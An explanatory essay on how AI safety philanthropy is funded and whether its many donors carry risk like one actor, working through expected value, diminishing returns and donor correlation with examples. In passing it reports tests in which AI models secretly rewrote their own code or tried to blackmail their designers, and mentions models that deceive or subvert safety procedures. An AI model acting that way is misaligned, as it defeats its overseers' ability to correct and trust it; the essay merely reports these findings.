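# Is AI safety philanthropy one large actor or many small ones?

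## Who funds AI safety, and why ask whether the funders are one actor?

AI safety philanthropy is private giving that aims to make a catastrophe from artificial intelligence less likely. Donors range from salaried professionals to billionaires, and they often back the same groups. For example, someone who earns $100,000 a year might give $10,000 to ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, has also supported MATS (*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, 2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a further $289,000 for MATS from the fortune of the software engineer Jaan Tallinn.

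A common view is that a donor giving $10,000 to MATS need not care how uncertain the result is. Her gift is such a small part of the field's funding that she can back whatever looks best on average and let other people's successes make up for her failures. That seems fine if the other donors are making different bets. It seems less sound if Coefficient and Tallinn picked MATS for the same reasons she did, because they would then be wrong whenever she was. Perhaps she should consider the combined size of all the gifts made for those reasons, which is very large. Or perhaps only the size of her own gift matters, since it is the only one she controls.

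### What the money is for

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of whole societies, including human extinction. People in the field mostly have two routes in mind. Someone could use an AI system as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, or the system could escape human control. On the second route, Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* warns of models that deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design. The worry extends beyond charities. The signers of a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, quoted in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 call for applications, include chief executives of leading AI companies.

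Nothing on that scale has happened, so the case rests on theory and warning signs. In an article asking other donors to join in, Coefficient Giving cites artificial tests in which models secretly rewrote their own code or tried to blackmail their designers. It also cites a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters, who estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Models reached some of those capabilities within months. A donor could accept all this evidence and still be very unsure how big the danger is or how much of it a grant removes.

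Some of the money pays for technical research. Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, works on safety procedures that hold up even when an AI model acts to subvert them. Some pays for evaluation, the measurement of what a model can do, ideally before its release. Percy Liang at Stanford University used a Coefficient grant to create Cybench, a set of tests for dangerous cybersecurity skills. Some pays for policy research at think tanks such as RAND and the Center for New American Security, which have studied how to enforce rules through AI chips and how to prevent the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

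Another category is training, which includes MATS and BlueDot Impact. BlueDot's online courses have trained more than 4,500 professionals, and MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Nobody can directly measure how much those careers lower the chance of a catastrophe.

### The funders

Much of this giving grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to seek the most good per unit of money or time. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* also describes it as a social and ideological movement that values empiricism, impartiality and in some cases technocracy. Transformer is a news outlet whose primary funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient, so these funders pay for some of the journalism about themselves. Impartiality is a major reason donors turn to AI. In *Grantmaking*,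 Longview Philanthropy commits its staff to counting every individual equally, including members of future generations. On that view, human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent future lives.

A few funders supply most of the money. The largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), though Good Ventures remains its main funder.

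Longview Philanthropy offers tailored advice on AI and on nuclear and biological threats to anyone giving more than $1 million a year (*Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has little money of its own. It organises rounds in which outside evaluators recommend grants, and Jaan Tallinn pays for the grants. Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023).

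Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, founded in 2019, that makes both grants and investments. Its Idealist page lists its AI interests as governance, policy, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Its past investments include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes much smaller grants, many of them to individuals and new projects. ARM Fund's *Grants* lists a past example of $200,000 towards computing resources for David Krueger's research group at the University of Cambridge.

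The newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) lists AI model safety among the first concerns of the foundation's "AI resilience" programme and promises support for independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme. Only part of the programme is AI safety in the sense above, since it also covers general biosecurity and AI's effects on children.

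### Who owns the money and who chooses

A donor owns the money, a grantmaker decides which groups get it, and a donor adviser recommends groups but leaves the decision to the donor. The distinction matters because the number of donors can be very different from the number of people judging which groups should get money.

Tuna and Moskovitz are donors, and Coefficient is the grantmaker that directs most of their giving. Coefficient Giving also reported in October 2025 that its partnerships team was advising over 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety and security. The next month, Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that it was turning its programme areas into funds that other donors could pay into. Donors can therefore choose from a menu of grants or leave the choice to Coefficient.

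Longview Philanthropy also plays both roles. Its researchers start from a long list of projects and investigate the promising ones, and a grant goes forward only if at least two team members consider it exceptional. Longview then sends the donor a written report with the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of what it will achieve. The donor can still veto the grant, but someone else has drawn up the list and gathered most of the evidence she uses to decide.

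The Survival and Flourishing Fund splits the roles more formally. It calls its evaluators "Recommenders" and Tallinn the "Funder". Twelve Recommenders took part in the 2025 round, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each and could adjust the final amounts.

### Expected value, risk and diminishing returns

Suppose the donor with $10,000 is choosing between two projects. One is a speculative piece of research with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good (the unit doesn't matter) and a 90% chance of doing none. The other is a training course that will certainly do 8 units. The expected value of an act is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For the research that comes to

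0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 units.

The course has an expected value of 8.

A risk-neutral donor ranks options by expected value alone, so she picks the research even though she knows it has a nine in ten chance of producing nothing. A risk-averse donor is willing to accept a lower expected value in return for less variable results, so she might well choose the course and its 8 certain units.

Longview Philanthropy describes its grantmaking as "risk-neutral" and follows a policy of "hits-based giving", which it takes from venture capital. It looks for neglected projects with a very large possible payoff and expects one great success to justify the whole effort.

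Real grants don't come with a stated probability like 10%. Coefficient Giving says that for goals like lowering the probability of a global catastrophe from bioterrorism, its staff find formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative, so they rely instead on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. Expected values in this field are therefore largely a matter of judgment, and people who share an outlook can make the same mistakes.

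Diminishing returns means that each further dollar to a cause achieves less than the one before, because sensible funders fill the best openings first. For example, the first $1 million given to a field might do 10 units of good and the second only 6. The Survival and Flourishing Fund builds this pattern into its grant rounds. Each Recommender specifies a "marginal utility function" for every application, a schedule of how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn specifies similar functions for deferring to each Recommender. The fund then uses all these functions to simulate many ways of delegating the money.

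Diminishing returns give even a risk-neutral donor a reason to dislike gambling with money. Let the field in the example have either $1 million for certain, or a coin flip between nothing and $2 million. On average it gets $1 million both ways. The certain million does 10 units of good. The coin flip does, on average,

½ × 0 + ½ × (10 + 6) = 8 units.

Nobody in the example minds variation for its own sake. The flip is worse simply because the second million buys less than the first.

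### Resource risk and outcome risk

The coin flip is an example of resource risk, which is uncertainty about how much money the field will have. Donors' shares can fall, a foundation can change its priorities, and a major donor can collapse, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did in 2022. Outcome risk is uncertainty about what the money achieves, including any harm it does. Research may lead nowhere, or a policy campaign may provoke a backlash that leaves the rules weaker than before.

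Diminishing returns to money give a donor a reason to want a steady supply of funds, but no similar reason to want a steady supply of successful grants. Suppose one grant has an even chance of cutting the probability of a catastrophe by two percentage points and otherwise does nothing, while another is certain to cut it by one point. Taking both possibilities together, the first grant also lowers the probability by one point, so a donor who cares only about whether the catastrophe happens has no reason to prefer either. (A possible backfire goes into the same average with a minus sign.) She would need a different reason to want steady successes, such as minding whether her own gift made any difference.

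Whether a group of donors counts as one actor can also depend on which of the two risks is considered. Longview Philanthropy runs a public pool, the Emerging Challenges Fund, to which 2,171 donors contributed in 2025. They are many separate sources of money, since they presumably have varied jobs and savings, and it would take something like a general recession for their giving to dry up all at once. But a single team of grantmakers decides how to spend the money, so any blind spot in the team's judgement affects every donor's contribution. Tallinn's rounds are closer to the reverse. They use many evaluators, who change from round to round, and this should spread the judgement at least a little. But all the money comes from one man's fortune, and a large enough loss on his investments could affect all the grantees in the same year.

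## Why are small donors advised to ignore risk?

The usual case for this advice is the smallness argument, which holds that a donor who supplies a tiny share of a cause's resources should be nearly risk-neutral. Its early advocates were mostly thinking about resource risk. They asked whether someone who plans to donate should take a risky job or hold risky investments in the hope of having more to give.

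### Where the argument comes from

Carl Shulman made the case in *Salary or startup?*, a January 2012 post for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on careers that do good. *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup*, a later guide for would-be founders, calls the post "seminal" in effective-altruism circles.

The post's example is Sam, a software engineer who earns $120,000 a year at Google, donates part of it and would like to start a company. The economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward followed thousands of American start-ups that had received venture capital and found that the average founding team made $9.2 million. But in two-thirds of the firms the founders' shares were eventually worth less than $1 million, and the top 2% of firms produced about half of all the gains. If Sam wanted the money only for himself, the first million would matter far more to him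 than the tenth. On one standard assumption about how much people dislike risk, Hall and Woodward valued a founding team's prospects at $0.9 million.

Donations are different because a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child. Shulman concludes that Sam can often treat a gift of $1,000 as no better than a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000. Sam could therefore take most of the risk with his donations, for instance by promising to give away half of any proceeds above $10 million. This applies only to donations that are small relative to the cause, since larger ones would use up the best opportunities.

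In *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* (2013), Paul Christiano, now a well-known AI safety researcher, gives as his "knee-jerk response" that an altruist should be risk-neutral, because one person's investments are minuscule next to those of all the world's philanthropists. He makes an exception for someone whose cause attracts few other donors. He then objects that other donors also lose money when markets fall, so a donor's small size protects the cause much less than it seems to. He still recommends risky investments, but his reason is that shares have historically returned so much more than safe assets that they look worthwhile even after a fairly cautious allowance for risk.

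Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, recommends rough risk neutrality for big charities that can easily absorb more money, arguing that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one (Tomasik 2013). For a new charity with only a few funders, he recommends risk aversion. Its first money decides whether it gets started, and its first employees are probably its best, so losing the seed money would do more damage than a windfall could make up for. He is less worried if the charity has many possible funders, because at least one or two of them will probably do well.

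He has similar advice for two altruists who each want to join a start-up with a 3% chance of paying $10 million apiece. If they join the same firm, there is a 3% chance that their cause gets anything. If they join separate firms with unrelated prospects, the chance is

1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%.

The expected amount of money is the same either way, so diminishing returns favour separate firms.

The version with the largest sums came from Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. In April 2022 he interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and published a summary that recommended a 10% chance of donating $15 billion over a guaranteed $1 billion. The journalist Matt Yglesias later criticised the summary. That November, Wiblin (2022) conceded in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* that it was somewhere between an oversimplification and an error. He now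 leaned towards the guaranteed billion, because spending $15 billion on fields as small as the ones Bankman-Fried cared about would multiply their resources two to five times, and the last grants would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first.

He would still gamble if every figure were a thousand times smaller. An extra $15 million over several years would increase funding for the fields he would most likely support by less than 1%, so the last dollar would do nearly as much good as the first.

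### How much does the risk cost?

All four authors rely on the same piece of mathematics, though none of them writes it out. Let V(W) be the good that a cause does with total funds W. Diminishing returns make V concave: it rises as the funds grow, but more and more slowly. The number g measures how quickly returns diminish:

g = −W × V″(W) / V′(W).

Here V′(W) is the good done by one more dollar, and V″(W) is how fast that good changes as the funds grow. When a cause's funds rise by 1%, the next dollar does about g% less good. If g is 0, returns don't diminish. If g is 1, V is logarithmic, so every doubling of the funds adds the same amount of good.

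Economists use the same number for personal spending and call it the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The prospect facing Hall and Woodward's founding team was worth $9.2 million at a coefficient of 0, $2.0 million at 1 and $0.9 million at 2.

Now suppose a donor takes a gamble that changes her contribution by a random amount X, with average m and variance s². (The variance is the average squared distance from m.) Suppose also that the result has nothing to do with how much money other donors will have. Since X is tiny compared with W, the slope and curvature of V are enough to approximate the average result:

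average of V(W + X) ≈ V(W + m) + ½ × V″(W) × s².

The slope contributes nothing beyond the shift to W + m, because the deviations above and below m cancel out. The curvature term is negative, since V″ is negative, and it is the harm done by the variation. Dividing it by V′(W) and dropping the minus sign turns that harm into dollars:

cost of the risk ≈ ½ × (g / W) × s².

Take a cause with g = 1 and W = $1 billion, of which our donor has $1 million. She can make an investment that turns her $1 million into $1.6 million or $0.5 million with equal chance. On average she ends up with $1.05 million, an expected gain of $50,000. Both results are $550,000 away from that average, so the variance is 550,000², and

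cost of the risk ≈ ½ × (1 / 1,000,000,000) × 550,000² ≈ $151.

The expected gain is over 300 times the cost of the risk. Even if returns diminished ten times as fast, the risk would cost her only about $1,500. The cost grows with the square of the stake, so someone who put $10,000 into the same investment would expect to gain $500 at a cost of about 1.5 cents.

With logarithmic returns, an exact calculation shows that the $1 million gamble is worth taking only if other donors supply more than $2 million. A donor who funds the whole cause herself should refuse it, because the gamble is only as good as a certain √(1.6 × 0.5) ≈ $0.89 million, which is less than the $1 million she started with.

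The same method applies to the choice between a certain $1 billion and a 10% chance of $15 billion. If a field already has $3.75 billion, the extra $15 billion would multiply its funds by five. The certain $1 billion then adds ln(4.75 / 3.75) ≈ 0.24 units of good, while the gamble adds 0.1 × ln 5 ≈ 0.16. But if the field already has $15 billion, the extra money would double its funds, and the gamble is slightly better, adding 0.069 units compared with 0.065. Wiblin says that someone could make a theoretical case for either option, and with logarithmic returns the better option does change within his range of two to five times.

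It is hard to know whether g is near 1 for a cause like AI safety. Wiblin notes that logarithmic returns follow from the framework 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems, if a problem's tractability stays fixed. Christiano considers them a fairly conservative assumption for altruistic projects. He adds that returns diminish faster in the short run, because someone with only one good idea for spending $1 million can think of others if she has time. Tomasik guesses that $1 billion of his own would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable to him as $1 million. If the value followed a simple power of the money, this would imply a g of at least 0.10 to 0.17, and returns would diminish much more slowly than logarithmic ones. The difference matters little to a small donor, because risk barely reduces the good she can expect to do at any of these values of g.

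Economists had a similar result in 1970, when Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published a theorem about risky public projects such as dams. Foldes and Rees summarise it in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*. Under certain conditions, the social cost of a project's risk tends to zero as the population grows, so a government can judge the project by its expected net benefit alone. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind's explanation that the result comes from spreading one risk over many people and doesn't require the government to hold many different investments.

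The $151 arises for the same reason. The donor's gamble is just as uncertain, but its result is added to a pool of $1 billion, so it barely changes what the next dollar can do. This is true even if no other donor wins, as long as the others still have their money.

### Should she mind whether her own gift works?

Someone who gives $10,000 to speculative research also faces outcome risk, and she may hate the thought of her gift achieving nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022; peer-reviewed version in *Philosophical Studies*, 2024) calls this attitude difference-making risk aversion. The difference a person makes is how much better the world is than it would have been if she had done nothing. A donor with this attitude dislikes variation in that difference, which may be unrelated to how much the state of the world varies. The four philosophers,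 then all at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argue that this attitude can't be pure benevolence, which they define as simply wanting the world to be better.

They think the attitude is common. In one of their examples, Mustafa has $1,000 and is choosing between a malaria charity and a deworming charity. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, and that the malaria charity is slightly better on average. Many people in his place would split the money, which cuts the chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%. But splitting lowers the expected good, and Mustafa's $1,000 has no noticeable effect on how risky the world is overall. So splitting makes sense only if he cares about the variation in how much good his own donation does.

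Their first argument against this attitude uses a case called "swap and sweeten". Someone is about to flip a fair coin, and the numbers show how good the world will be:

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

If A's two results are swapped, the world gets 10 on heads and 20 on tails. This changes nothing important, since there is still an even chance of 10 and of 20. Adding a small amount x to the result on tails then gives B. B must be better than A, because it is just as likely to reach 10 and to reach 20, and only B can exceed 20. In technical terms, B *stochastically dominates* A.

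But A makes a difference of exactly 10 whichever way the coin lands. B makes a difference of nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. Someone who is averse to variation in her own difference will therefore choose A if x is small enough, even though B is better for the world. For example, suppose she values a difference at its square root. A is worth √10 ≈ 3.16 to her and B is worth ½ × √(20 + x), so she prefers A for any x below 20. (A footnote in the working paper puts the limit at 2.5, which looks like a slip.)

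The second argument involves two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe and a risky way of saving lives. The safe option always saves two lives but also does a small harm, say equivalent to losing half a life. The risky option has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. The two risky projects have opposite results, so if both men choose the risky option, exactly one succeeds.

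Under the square-root rule, Safe is worth √1.5 ≈ 1.22 to each man and Risky is worth ½ × √4 = 1. Both therefore choose Safe, and together they save the equivalent of three lives. If both had chosen Risky, they would have saved four for certain. Each man's caution about his own record led to a worse outcome without reducing any uncertainty about the total.

Greaves and colleagues distinguish Rio and Renzo's failure from more ordinary failures among well-meaning people, such as guessing wrongly what the others will do. When everyone has the same beliefs and maximises the same measure of expected good, nobody can improve on the combination of choices with the highest expected good by changing only their own choice, so they can settle on it once each expects the others to do their part. Rio and Renzo can't settle on Risky, because each would rather switch to Safe even if he knew the other was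 choosing Risky.

### What if the risky projects succeed together?

The case for bold giving in the story of Rio and Renzo depends heavily on the assumption that their risky projects have opposite results. If the projects instead succeed or fail together, perhaps because both depend on the same scientific theory, the pair saves either eight lives or none. The average is still four, but someone who is averse to bad total outcomes could now reasonably prefer the safe three. The table applies the square-root rule to the pair's total.

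| What the pair chooses | Lives saved | Average | Average square root |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Both Risky, opposite results | 4 for certain | 4 | 2.00 |
| Both Risky, unrelated results | 0, 4 or 8 (chances ¼, ½, ¼) | 4 | 1.71 |
| Both Risky, same result | 0 or 8 (even chance) | 4 | 1.41 |
| Both Safe | 3 for certain | 3 | 1.73 |

A risk-neutral person prefers Risky in every row. The cautious person prefers it only when the results are opposite, and narrowly rejects it when they are unrelated. She isn't concerned with anyone's personal record either, so the charge against Rio and Renzo doesn't apply to her.

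Swap and sweeten has the same hidden feature, since B helps on tails, when the world would otherwise be at its worst. If B paid out on heads instead, the world would end up at 30 + x or at 0, and B would no longer dominate A. Neither change makes difference-making risk aversion defensible, because it still gives the wrong answer in the original cases. But the changes do show that "don't worry about risk" doesn't follow from "don't worry about your own record".

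The square roots in the table are calculated as if the two projects' results were all that was at stake. If the eight lives were a tiny addition to a large and unrelated total, even a cautious person would hardly care how the projects were related, for the same reason that the $1 million gamble cost only $151.

Donors to AI safety might worry more specifically that nobody can give them reliable probabilities. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this too, with two urns of 100 balls. One urn has 50 black balls and 50 red, and the other has an unknown mixture. Bussaba wins if the ball drawn from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball drawn from hers is red. A win saves ten lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown one. Someone who dislikes unknown odds in her own results will pick the known urn. Yet if both women pick the unknown urn, their bets are opposite, so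 exactly one of them will win and together they are certain to save the larger number.

The philosophers don't claim that difference-making risk aversion is always wrong. They accept that a person might want steady results because such results make her life feel more meaningful, but they doubt that this is coherent if she wants the meaning to come from being benevolent.

They also mention that Rio and Renzo could avoid this problem by being averse to variation in the difference they make *together*. Both would then choose Risky, since the joint result is certain. But it is hard to say why the group should include only those two and not everyone who is trying to do good. They suspect that widening the group would lead back to ordinary benevolence.

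### The two premises

One premise of the smallness argument is that the donor supplies a small share of the resources. Shulman's exception for huge donations and Tomasik's for new charities both cover cases where this is false. A gift of $10,000 is tiny next to the budget of a whole field, but it could be most of a new project's funding. Whether the gift then counts as small depends on whether other donors know about the project and would fund it if this donor couldn't.

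The other premise is that her results are unrelated to other donors' results, which is why the derivation above held everyone else's money fixed while she gambled. Arrow and Lind needed a similar condition, that a project's benefits be independent of people's incomes. According to the textbook chapter *The Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Foldes and Rees argued that few projects may satisfy this condition under a real tax system.

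Christiano already doubted this premise in 2013, and Tomasik agreed that donors' wealth moves together but guessed that the effect was not huge. After FTX collapsed, Wiblin wrote that he should have told his listeners that the advice only applies if they aren't taking the same risks as everyone else in the field. Our donor with $10,000 for MATS can check the size of her share from public grant records, but to find out whether she is taking the same risks as MATS's other donors, she would have to know what they own and why they chose MATS.

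## When do many donors carry risk like a single one?

After FTX collapsed, the economist Philip Trammell examined what he calls the "small fish in a big pond" argument, that being small justifies a funder in taking risks with its investments. He objects that this is true only if other funders' results are uncorrelated with its own.

His example is a billionaire who is saving for his own future and would do best with 60% of his $1 billion in shares and 40% in bonds. The billionaire gives 1,000 managers $1 million each to invest. If 999 of them choose the 60/40 split, the last one should choose it too. She would be wrong to put everything into shares on the grounds that $1 million hardly matters to a billionaire. Her shares would fall when the other managers' shares did, so her losses would come when he was already poorer. If every manager reasoned this way, he would own only shares.

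A cause with 1,000 donors carries risk like a cause with a single donor if they all invest in the same markets. In a good year the other donors have plenty to give, so a small donor's extra dollar goes to a weaker project. In a bad year an extra dollar could do much more, but she has fewer dollars to give. Trammell accepts the smallness argument for a bet that only she can make, such as a private coin flip at slightly favourable odds. She should be willing to stake all her charitable money on that. Founding a start-up is partly a bet of this kind, but start-ups also tend to boom and fail with the stock market.

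The Arrow-Lind theorem has the same limit, because a larger population shrinks each person's share of a project's risk but doesn't make the returns independent of people's incomes. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, by Baumstark and Gollier, therefore applies the result to benefits independent of the economy's systematic risk, meaning the ups and downs that affect nearly everyone together. According to *Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, the vast majority of projects don't meet this condition, because their returns are highest when the economy is doing well. Governments that ignore this approve more projects than they can afford and often have to ration the money.

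### The variance of the total

Let n donors each face a result with variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two of them. To find the variance of their total, take its deviation from the average, square it and average the outcome. The square contains one term for each donor, and these average s². It also contains a cross term for each ordered pair of donors, which multiplies one donor's deviation by the other's. There are n(n − 1) of these, and they average r × s². So

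variance of the total = n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s² = n × s² × [1 + (n − 1)r].

Suppose n donors have equal stakes, the outcome of each stake has standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two outcomes is r. The variance of the combined outcome is n × s² if r is 0 and n² × s² if r is 1. A single donor with n times the stake would also face a variance of n² × s².

It is easier to picture this as an effective number of donors. Suppose that k equal, independent donors held the same money and made the same kind of bet. Each would have n/k times as much at stake and so a variance of (n/k)² × s². The variance of their total would be k times that, or n² × s² / k. Setting this equal to the formula above gives

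effective number of donors = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

A large group of donors whose correlation with each other is r carries risk like about 1/r independent donors, however many people join. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 donors count as 9.9 independent donors, and a million count as just under 10.

In *When should altruists be financially risk-averse*, Tomasik uses the law of large numbers to argue that a charity with many possible funders can worry less about risk. In its usual form, the law applies to independent results, whose average becomes more stable as their number grows. If donors' results are correlated, adding more donors removes only the risk they don't share.

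The formula assumes that all donors have the same amount of money. If a few donors hold most of it, the effective number of donors is smaller, even if all their results are independent.

### A thousand donors take the same bet

Suppose 1,000 donors with $1 million each are the only funders of a cause with logarithmic returns. All of them can take the earlier bet, which has an equal chance of turning $1 million into $1.6 million or $0.5 million. It was a very good bet for one small donor acting alone.

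If each donor's result depends on her own coin flip, they should all accept. Together they end up with $1.05 billion on average, with a standard deviation of only about $17 million. Removing that uncertainty would be worth about $144,000 to them, while their expected gain is $50 million.

Now let a single coin decide everyone's result. The cause ends up with either $1.6 billion or $500 million. The average is still $1.05 billion, but under logarithmic returns this prospect is only as good as a certain

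√(1,600 × 500) ≈ $894 million,

so the donors would have done better to keep their original $1 billion.

The correlation at which they should stop accepting comes from the earlier approximation for the cost of a risk, ½ × (g / W) × variance. Here g is 1 and W is the expected total, $1,050 million. The expected gain is $50 million, so the donors break even when

½ × (1 / 1,050) × variance = 50,

which makes the variance 105,000 (in millions of dollars, squared). With one shared coin the variance is 550² = 302,500. Break-even therefore comes at about 105,000 / 302,500 ≈ 0.35 of the fully shared risk. In a group this large, that is also the correlation, and it corresponds to about 2.9 effective donors.

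| Correlation between donors | Effective number of donors | Approximate worth of the bet to the cause ($ million) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 1,048 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1,035 |
| 0.35 | 2.9 | 999 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 978 |
| 1 | 1 | 906 (exactly: 894) |

The approximation is a bit rough for a bet this large. In an exact calculation, three independent donors who split the $1 billion equally would do slightly better to refuse, since the bet is worth $997 million to them, while four should accept. The break-even correlation also depends on how the donors' results are related. If there is a probability r that a single coin decides every donor's result, and otherwise each donor has her own coin, the break-even r is about 0.30, so the example can't support an estimate more precise than "about a third".

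A correlation of 0.1 does little harm here. It reduces the effective number of donors from 1,000 to about ten, but ten independent donors still keep about $35 million of the $50 million expected gain, which is enough to make the bet worthwhile. Correlation among donors matters only if it is high enough for the particular bet, and that threshold would be lower for a bet with a smaller expected gain.

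### What should one of the thousand do?

Suppose that 999 donors have already bet on the shared coin and only one has yet to choose. If the coin lands well, the others will have $1,598.4 million, and if it lands badly they will have $499.5 million. She can add to these totals in two ways:

| Her choice | Total if the coin lands well ($ million) | Total if it lands badly ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
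| Accept | 1,600 | 500 |
| Decline | 1,599.4 | 500.5 |

If she accepts, the cause gains $0.6 million in the good case and loses $0.5 million in the bad one. But with logarithmic returns, a dollar is worth 3.2 times as much in the bad case, when the cause has $500 million, as in the good case, when it has $1,600 million. The possible loss outweighs the possible gain, so she should decline. Accepting would be as bad for the cause as losing about $279,000 for certain, even though her own expected gain is $50,000.

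If the other 999 have all declined, she should accept. They have $999 million whatever happens, so the risk costs only about $151, as in the original calculation. Whether she should accept depends on how much the others have already staked.

To find the best total stake, let the group bet a fraction f of its $1 billion on the shared coin. It will have either 1 + 0.6f or 1 − 0.5f times its original money. Staking a little more is worthwhile until the extra gain in the good case matches the extra loss in the bad one:

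0.6 / (1 + 0.6f) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.5f).

The solution is f = 1/6, so a coordinated group would stake one sixth of its money. It would end up with either $1,100 million or about $917 million, a gamble as good as a guaranteed $1,004 million. Each donor could stake a sixth of her money, or 167 donors could stake everything while the rest staked nothing. Either way, sharing one coin cuts the value of the opportunity from nearly $50 million to about $4 million.

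The last donor can reach this answer by ordinary causal reasoning. She treats the others' choices as facts she can't change and asks what her $1 million would add in each case, without having to imagine that she is deciding for all 1,000.

A small donor does need to know what the other donors hold. *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints* recommends that altruists move the combined investments of donors with similar values towards the best mix, even if their own portfolios then look odd. If the other donors are too cautious, a small donor should take more risk, as Trammell also says. He adds that his advice assumes the other funders won't respond by changing their own investments. He knows of no thorough analysis of what happens when funders with different attitudes to risk all try to correct the same pool.

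Since other donors' losses matter so much, a small donor should be willing to give up some return to avoid sharing them. *Uncorrelated investments for altruists* (2020) tries to estimate how much. It assumes logarithmic returns and a community of altruists who all hold a standard mix of shares and bonds, using the best amount of borrowing. Before borrowing, the mix earns an expected 3% a year. The paper then supposes that a small donor finds an equally volatile asset that earns only 1% but is uncorrelated with the mix.

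Moving all her money into it is as good as a guaranteed extra return of 0.7% a year, or $7,000 on $1 million. According to the post, the example is probably not accurate. The result also depends on the others already holding the right amount of the standard mix, since another dollar in that mix would then add almost nothing.

### How closely does the value of giving follow the markets?

The 1,000 donors were the only source of money for their cause. Most causes have other sources, and Trammell argues that many of these also rise and fall with the markets. In a boom, governments can spend more on malaria and rural Kenyans may be better nourished, so a charity's next dollar saves slightly fewer lives. He says he has no good estimate of how strong this effect is.

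One reader replied that he was claiming far too much. The reader argued that share prices follow the world economy only loosely and poor countries' economies even more loosely, and that many of the worst problems in poor countries come from natural disasters, which have little to do with markets. The reader's main point was that a philanthropist has a reason to take more risk than an ordinary saver if her need for money follows the markets less closely than the saver's does, even if the correlation isn't zero.

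Trammell knew of studies that found no correlation, or even a negative one, between share returns and economic growth. He left the question open but offered the researchers a bet that world output will be higher in 30 years than it is today if world shares return an average of 10% a year over that period, and lower if they lose 10% a year. That seems right for extreme cases, but a donor can't infer much from it about the next five years.

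A Coefficient Giving researcher also argued that, over a few years, the main resources of the rural poor (government spending, foreign aid and subsistence farming) move with world markets much less than an ordinary portfolio does. Over decades, those resources and world markets probably do move together. But a foundation that earns 7% a year and spends 7% a year will have spent about three-quarters of its present assets within 20 years, so the long-run correlation affects only the remaining quarter.

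The researcher also cited an estimate of how fast returns diminish for GiveWell's top charities, which put g at about 0.38. The correlation and g work together. In the 1,000-donor example, the group should accept the bet only if

g × r < 0.35, approximately.

If g is 0.38, the group should refuse only if the correlation is above roughly 0.9, but if g is 2, a correlation of 0.18 would be too high. Trammell thinks 0.38 is probably a considerable underestimate for this purpose, because it measures what happens when GiveWell-style spending grows and everything else stays the same. It leaves out the changes in other spending that come with a boom or a crash.

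This reply works better for global poverty than for AI safety. Harvests and foreign aid partly insulate a malaria charity's beneficiaries from a stock market crash, but they don't protect a group like MATS. When a few funders supply most of a field's money, how closely those funders' fortunes move together matters most. Their fortunes could be highly correlated even if share prices had no connection with the world economy.

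### When grants fail together

The risk discussed so far is to the donors' money. Correlation between the results of their grants is a separate issue, because a donor who cares only about expected good has no general reason to want steady successes.

In *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026), the donation adviser Jack Lewars borrows a figure from venture capital, where only about 4% of investments return more than ten times their cost. At that rate, he warns, a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of getting no big success. That calculation (0.96⁵) assumes that the grants are independent. If all five depend on the same theory of how AI will develop, the chance is 96%, and making 100 such grants wouldn't lower it.

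The expected number of successes from five grants is 0.2 in both cases. Lewars's donor may find a long run of failures hard to bear, but correlation doesn't reduce the average good she does unless the first success is worth more than later ones.

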